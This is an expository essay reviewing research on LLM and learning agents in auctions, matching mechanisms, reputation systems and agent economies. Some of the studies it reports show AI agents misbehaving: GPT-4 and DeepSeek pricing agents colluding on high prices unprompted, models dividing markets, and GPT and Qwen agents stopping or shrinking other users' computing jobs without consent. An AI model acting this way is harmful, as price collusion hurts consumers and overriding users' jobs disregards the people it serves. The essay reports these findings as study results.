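The auction experiments above had no human bidders. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, updated September 2026) compared five models with people in published experiments. The researchers had to reconstruct the human errors from summary statistics, so small differences in error size mean little.

In one second-price experiment, 67% of people's bids were above the item's value to the bidder and 6% were below it. Most of the models that erred tended to bid too low instead. Among bids that missed the value by more than 2%, 81% of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini 2.0 Flash's were too low. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the exception, with about two-thirds of its errors too high. Because the second-highest bid sets the price, people's mistakes tend to raise the seller's revenue above what the theory predicts, while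 most of these models' mistakes would lower it.

GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly at equilibrium in second-price and first-price auctions. In second-price auctions, its average error was 0.2% of the average optimal bid, compared with about 5.6% for people and 8.7% for GPT-4o. In first-price auctions, which have no dominant strategy, its error was 0.1%, compared with about 25% for people. In the clock auction, GPT-5-mini stated the dominant strategy but never completed the step-by-step procedure, so it recorded no bids.

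GPT-5-mini did less well when the item had the same value for everyone but each bidder had only a rough estimate of it. The winner is then likely to be the bidder who overestimated most, and bidders who ignore this tend to overpay. In first-price auctions of this kind, GPT-5-mini's error was 30%, which is far from the theory but lower than the roughly 48% for people.

The evidence on matching comes from Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino's *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026). They had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash act for five applicants competing for five places, ran each of many settings 100 times, and counted how often applicants submitted their true ranking. The human figures in the table come from earlier experiments.

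| Mechanism | Strategy-proof for applicants? | Truthful models | Truthful people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | about 70% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | mostly 70–90% (Gemini only) | 56–96% |

In random serial dictatorship, applicants take turns in a random order to get their favourite remaining place. It is the simplest of the four and has the largest gap between models and people, though the human experiments used different instructions. The comparison is better for deferred acceptance, because Hoshino and colleagues reused the instructions and some of the preferences from the human experiment.

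The efficiency-adjusted version of deferred acceptance cancels applications that block someone else without helping the applicant. People are more truthful under this rule than under the ordinary version, even though lying can sometimes help them. The models were less truthful under it, which is consistent with the theory, but their lies often left them worse off.

The results for top trading cycles fit Varian's claim poorly. In this procedure, each applicant points to their favourite place and each place points to its highest-priority applicant. Everyone in a closed loop gets what they pointed to and leaves, and the rest repeat the process. Reporting preferences truthfully is a dominant strategy, but Gemini was less truthful than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, which is not strategy-proof. The procedure is harder to follow than the others, so Gemini may have failed to understand it or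 tried to game it. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell which. They also ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off, so their results may understate what the model can do.

Models exploited a rule that rewards misreporting preferences. Under the Boston mechanism, which Boston's public schools once used, places become final in each round. A student who tries for a popular school and fails may find their second choice already full, so ranking a safer school first can help. Many of the models did this and got better places as a result, while some other applicants got worse ones. People also misreport under this mechanism, but in experiments they often do it in the wrong way. A flawed rule that people exploit poorly could therefore fail badly with machines. The models had an unusual advantage in this test, because the prompts revealed everyone's preferences.

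Hoshino and colleagues also let the models negotiate without a central mechanism. They looked for *stable* outcomes, in which no applicant and place would both prefer each other to what they got. Deferred acceptance produced a stable outcome at least 86% of the time in every setting, while negotiation with random pairings in each round never did so more than 60% of the time. Rules were still useful even when every participant was a capable language model.

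The models sometimes named a mechanism and its dominant strategy when the prompt had mentioned neither, so they may have been recalling textbooks. The larger hope in the 2015 article was for new mechanisms, and recall is a problem there because no textbook describes them. Claude Sonnet 5 applied a standard result to the wrong auction, which seems to be a mistake of recall too, and the models in the two-player beauty contest missed a dominant strategy. The newest models have played well in card games that they could not have memorised, so they may also cope with unfamiliar mechanisms, but these matching and auction experiments tested only well-known ones.

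### Bidders that learn from experience

Many advertisers leave their bidding to simpler programs that learn from results, as the poker programs did. Kolumbus and Nisan's *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) identified an unexpected weakness in the second-price auction when such programs do the bidding.

Suppose two programs bid against each other in thousands of auctions where the winner pays the runner-up's bid. The item is always worth $30 to one program and $25 to the other. The first program soon learns to bid more than $25. The second then loses with any bid up to $25, so it gets no evidence that $25 is a better bid than $15, and it keeps bidding lower amounts some of the time. As a result, the seller earns less than the $25 per item that the theory predicts.

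*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) proved that the problem extends to deterministic truthful auctions in general when the winner's program learns at least as fast as the runner-up's. The problem also depends on each bidder's value staying the same from round to round. According to *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020), similar programs learn to bid truthfully in second-price auctions when each bidder draws a new value every round. Either bidder might then win, so a low bid can lose an auction worth winning. Fixed values seem the more realistic assumption for advertising, because auctions take place every second while advertisers' values may stay stable for a day or a week.

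Aggarwal and colleagues propose adding some randomness. For example, a seller could occasionally pick one bidder at random and sell them the item at a random price, provided they bid at least that much. The second program would then miss profitable purchases when it bid too low, and would learn to bid its value. The seller sometimes sells to the wrong bidder, but a randomised auction can still earn more than a second-price auction with a minimum price, which Roger Myerson proved in 1981 earns the most from rational bidders in the standard setting. So the best auction for rational bidders isn't necessarily the best one for programs that learn.

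The argument about proxy bidders is also less certain when the proxies are learning programs, because they may not play the equilibrium strategies that the revelation principle assumes. Kolumbus and Nisan found that in second-price auctions, users can gain by misstating their values to their own learning programs, whereas in first-price auctions, telling the program the truth is a dominant strategy. If these results carry over to real advertising, the first-price rule, which once caused the bidding wars, may now encourage advertisers to be honest with their proxies.

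The seller can earn even less if the programs can pay one another. In the example, the first program could pay the second $5 a round to bid nothing, then win the item for free. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows that learning bidders have an incentive to make such payments in second-price auctions, and that the seller's revenue could fall to zero. People also rig auctions this way. Strategy-proofness doesn't prevent it, because it ensures only that a bidder acting alone can't gain by misreporting. Nor does it stop one owner from profiting by bidding under several names in some auctions for several items.

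## Rules, identity and trust in an economy of AI agents

Parkes and Wellman expected AI agents to belong to many parties with conflicting goals. Someone who designs a marketplace for these agents can choose its rules but cannot program the traders, because other people have built them to serve their own interests.

Many AI researchers assume instead that one designer programs all the agents to cooperate, as a company might with the robots in its own warehouse. Parkes and Wellman replied that this approach and economic design differ only in how much power they assume the designer has. If a robot blocks an aisle, the warehouse company can rewrite its program. On this view, economic design is for cases where nobody controls all the agents, as in a marketplace, where the operator has to make such behavior unprofitable.

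Each owner still controls their own agent and can use that control against other owners. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh consider agents that bargain for their owners. An owner can gain by sending an agent that puts less weight on reaching a deal. If two agents are dividing $100 and one will refuse anything below $60, a flexible opponent should accept $40. But if both owners send agents that refuse anything below $60, they reach no deal and neither owner gets anything.

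### A mediator for the prisoner's dilemma

Parkes and Wellman also described an option between programming the agents and changing the game. The designer adds a *mediator*, a trusted program that players may authorise to act for them under published rules. Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 4 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. Without a mediator, rational players both defect.

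If both players authorise the mediator, it cooperates for both. If only one does, the mediator defects for that player. The table shows the resulting payoffs.

| Your choice | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other authorises the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Authorise the mediator | 6 | 1 | 4 |

Authorising the mediator is a weakly dominant strategy, and if both players do it they get 4 each. It beats defecting only when the other player also authorises. A player who expects the other to defect gets 1 either way and has no reason to switch from defecting, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

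Any chance that the other player will authorise the mediator is enough to break the tie, so the tie may matter little if the mediator is free to use. With a fee of 0.1, authorising is no longer dominant, and it is worthwhile only if you think the other player is more than about 3% likely to authorise too. Both players also have to trust the mediator to follow its rules.

Agents might be able to cooperate without a third party if they can read each other's code. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2004 result by Moshe Tennenholtz that programs can cooperate in equilibrium, even in a game played only once, if they condition their play on each other's source code. A simple way to do this is for a program to cooperate only with an exact copy of itself.

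A mediator serves the players, but it may also affect other people. If the players are rival sellers and "cooperate" means charging a high price, the same program would run a cartel.

### Markets built for machines

In 2011, two Amazon sellers used programs to price the same biology book, *The Making of a Fly*. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of updates multiplied both prices by about 1.27. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million in 52 rounds, and the higher price reached $23.7 million before anyone stepped in. Slightly undercutting a rival and charging a premium for a better reputation are both reasonable rules, but neither program had any estimate of what the book was worth. Parkes and Wellman's ideal agent would not have made this mistake, so the case is mainly a warning about agents that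 fall far short of the ideal.

Even perfectly rational traders may join the speed race in finance. Most stock exchanges execute trades continuously. When news changes a share's value, the fastest trader can buy at the old price from someone who has not yet updated their offer, so firms spend heavily to save millionths of a second. Parkes and Wellman discussed periodic auctions as a remedy. If an exchange collects orders and executes them together once a second, a trader who is 100 microseconds faster has an advantage only when news arrives in the last 100 microseconds before an auction, or 0.01% of the time.

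Periodic auctions would help less when many agents make the same mistake at once. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent may make correlated errors, which do not cancel out across a market. They note that automated trading probably worsened the "flash crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

Parkes and Wellman's other example was the combinatorial prediction market. An ordinary prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a 30% chance. People with better information can profit by trading, which moves the price towards their estimate. A combinatorial market also takes bets on combinations of events, such as a drought and a rise in wheat prices. Thirty yes-or-no events have over a billion possible combinations of outcomes. People could not follow so many, but software might. Even for software, keeping all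 the prices consistent is computationally hard in general.

### Cheap identities

Software agents can easily trade under several names, which can break rules that work well when each participant has only one. In the standard extension of the second-price auction to several items, each winner pays an amount equal to the loss their presence causes the other bidders. Suppose two items are for sale and two bidders each want only the pair, which is worth $10 to the first and $8 to the second. If both bid honestly, the first bidder wins and pays $8.

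Now suppose the second bidder uses *false-name bidding*, entering under two names that each bid $9 for one item. Their combined $18 beats the rival's $10, so the two names win. If either name were absent, the rival would win with its $10 bid, so the auction charges each name that $10 minus the other name's $9, or $1. The second bidder gets a pair worth $8 to it for $2, even though the pair is worth more to the rival. Selling the items only as a pair would prevent this here, but would be wasteful if some bidders wanted just one.

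Reputation is also less effective when agents can get new names at little or no cost. An agent can shed a bad reputation by re-entering under a new name, which is called *whitewashing*. If an agent can gain $50 by cheating and a new name is free, the prospect of a bad reputation will not deter it. Parkes and Wellman's remedies include imposing a cost on all newcomers, such as an entry fee or worse terms until they have built up a record. In this example, the cost has to exceed $50. Honest newcomers have to pay it too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

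Better identification might reduce that cost. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest *proof of personhood*, a credential showing that a unique human stands behind an account. Some systems establish this by scanning a person's iris. Proof of personhood would stop one person from claiming many people's shares of a benefit, but it seems less useful in an auction between companies, where one person may legitimately run many agents.

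Tomašev and colleagues also propose that marketplaces sign digital records of a seller's completed deals. The seller keeps these records, and a buyer who trusts the marketplace can check the signature, so an agent could take a good reputation from one platform to another. But a seller could withhold the bad records or come back under a new name with no records, so buyers would still have reason to distrust newcomers. Some of the identifiers Tomašev and colleagues describe need no registration, which makes changing names easier.

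Copying raises the further question of whether a copy is a new participant at all. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, simulated a market in which 16 providers planned routes for eight customers. They copied each provider's planning skill once and ran the same 64 tasks under three sets of rules:

- Each copy was a new supplier with its own account, which made 40 participants in all.
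- Each copy was extra capacity that its original owner licensed out, which left 24 participants. A temporary program without an account did each task, and the owner received the payment.
- Each copy was a successor that inherited its original's commitments but not its money, which again made 40. Original and successor shared the duty to do a task, and whichever did it got paid.

The technical work, including the routes and completion times, was identical in all three runs, so whether a copy counts as a false name, a tool or an heir depends on the rules. The simulation cannot show which rules are best, because every task succeeded and nobody had to answer for a failure.

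### Whether reputation can replace law

Parkes and Wellman hoped that designers could build the rules of an economy of AIs from scratch. Gurney and Morstatter give a good reason to try: human institutions suit participants who learn skills slowly and remain a single person. A service contract, for example, assumes that whoever has the skill also does the work, bears the liability and gets paid. With software, these could be four different parties.

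There may be little chance to start from scratch, however. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to drift into the existing human economy unless someone intervenes. A separate "sandbox" economy could stop a crash among agents from spreading, but a completely sealed one would be useless, and no single actor can decide how open it should be. They recommend small pilots, such as running a university campus's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles. New rules seem feasible on that scale, but elsewhere agents will mostly have to use markets that people built for themselves, as Wellman expected in 1995.

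Parkes and Wellman left open whether reputation could work without law. Hadfield and Koh give some reason to think it could, pointing out that merchants relied heavily on private records and exclusive clubs before there was a regulatory state. But they also argue that legal identity became necessary once people traded with strangers, and that credit rating agencies could not work without it. Agents might also erase or falsify their records. Hadfield and Koh cite a theoretical result by Harry Pei that when participants can manipulate their records, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived participants but can sometimes survive among those with medium-length lives.

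Reputation punishes cheats only by taking away future business, which will not deter an agent from one very large fraud. So reputation probably needs the backing of law, but it is unclear whom the law should punish. The simplest answer is to register every agent to a person or company that is liable for whatever it does. Hadfield and Koh object that the law rarely holds people liable for what they could not foresee, and someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" can foresee almost none of what it will do. Another option is to make agents legal persons, as companies are, with their own assets that courts could seize. Tomašev and colleagues would apply the company model to groups of agents that act together, because it may be impossible to blame any one of them.

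None of these three works cites the 2015 article, so it shouldn't get credit for their proposals. Two of them are indirectly linked to it because they cite Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), whose many authors include Parkes and Wellman.

### High prices without an agreement

The 2015 article left open two problems that have since become easier to study. The first is that sellers' agents could collude without anyone telling them to, which would be a problem even if every agent had a verified identity and a liable owner.

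A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how patient sellers can keep prices high without an agreement or a mediator. Suppose that in each round two sellers get 4 each if both charge a high price and 1 each if both charge a low one, while a seller who undercuts the other gets 6. Each keeps its price high until the other undercuts, then charges the low price forever. If a seller values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, keeping the price high is worth 4/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth 6 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the price high is therefore at least as good as undercutting whenever δ is 0.4 or more.

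In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents received each other's past prices and their own sales, but had no information about how demand worked and no way to communicate. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest colluding or retaliating. In 21 runs with each of two prompts, the agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, defined as the Nash equilibrium price for a single round.

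The two prompts differed by a few lines. One repeated the emphasis on long-run profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. The first led to higher prices, with profits close to a monopolist's. To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound some runs and replaced an agent's notes with notes about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged more. In an updated version of the study, the main results hold for GPT-5.2, so more capable models do not seem to solve the problem. High prices can be rational for patient sellers, so there is no obvious reason why greater capability would prevent them.

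Real sellers differ from one another more than these agents do. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in a similar market, using agents built on DeepSeek-R1. They made agents patient or impatient by changing the time horizon in the prompt.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
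| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal data on past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion looks fragile in most of these cases, but three sellers colluded more successfully than two. Using models of different sizes did not prevent collusion either. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, the smaller model followed the larger one's lead, and prices ended up 21% above the competitive level.

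Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the GPT-4 experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found weaker collusion. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit-focused prompt and 29% with the other prompt. Garra then tried three remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but did not eliminate overcharging. Deducting the damages a seller could expect to pay for overcharging brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding another active seller lowered them further. These results support Parkes and Wellman's emphasis on incentives over instructions. But a regulator charging damages would have to estimate the competitive price, which is easy to calculate only in a simulation.

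Sellers can also collude by dividing up a market rather than raising prices together. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language models running firms with several products did this, again without communicating. It also cites work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents.

### When each user has their own agent

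Agents with different owners may also fail to cooperate even when a sensible compromise is available. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving all users with teams in which each user had their own agent. The study used five recent models and 77 scenarios in four settings, and the teams did worse in every setting.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that could not cover all their jobs. For example, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens of model output, but the budget was 100 million. With Claude Opus 5, a coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value on average. Teams achieved 30% when they could exchange messages and 7% when they could not. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew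 from 4 to 16.

Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, on average between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, presumably because the interference freed budget for more valuable jobs. A rule against touching other people's jobs would protect users but might worsen the group result, unless agents could trade their shares of the budget.

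In another setting, agents put together a shared food order or booking, and one user made a special request. The agent that completed the order had almost always been sent the request, but had it in view only 47–67% of the time when it did so. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Claude Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without any change. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference.

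A lead did help with the computing budget. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, even though each user still had their own agent. In a third setting, a fully booked clinic, more specific instructions about urgent patients raised the success rate of Claude Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator.

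These results give some support to the rival premise that one designer should make the agents cooperate, because a single coordinator usually did better by default. But a coordinator needs every user to trust it with their request, and competing companies might not. The teams also had no prices or auctions, so the experiments did not test the kind of rules Parkes and Wellman had in mind. The checkout rule worked by making sure each agent had read what the others wanted before it acted, without changing anyone's incentives.
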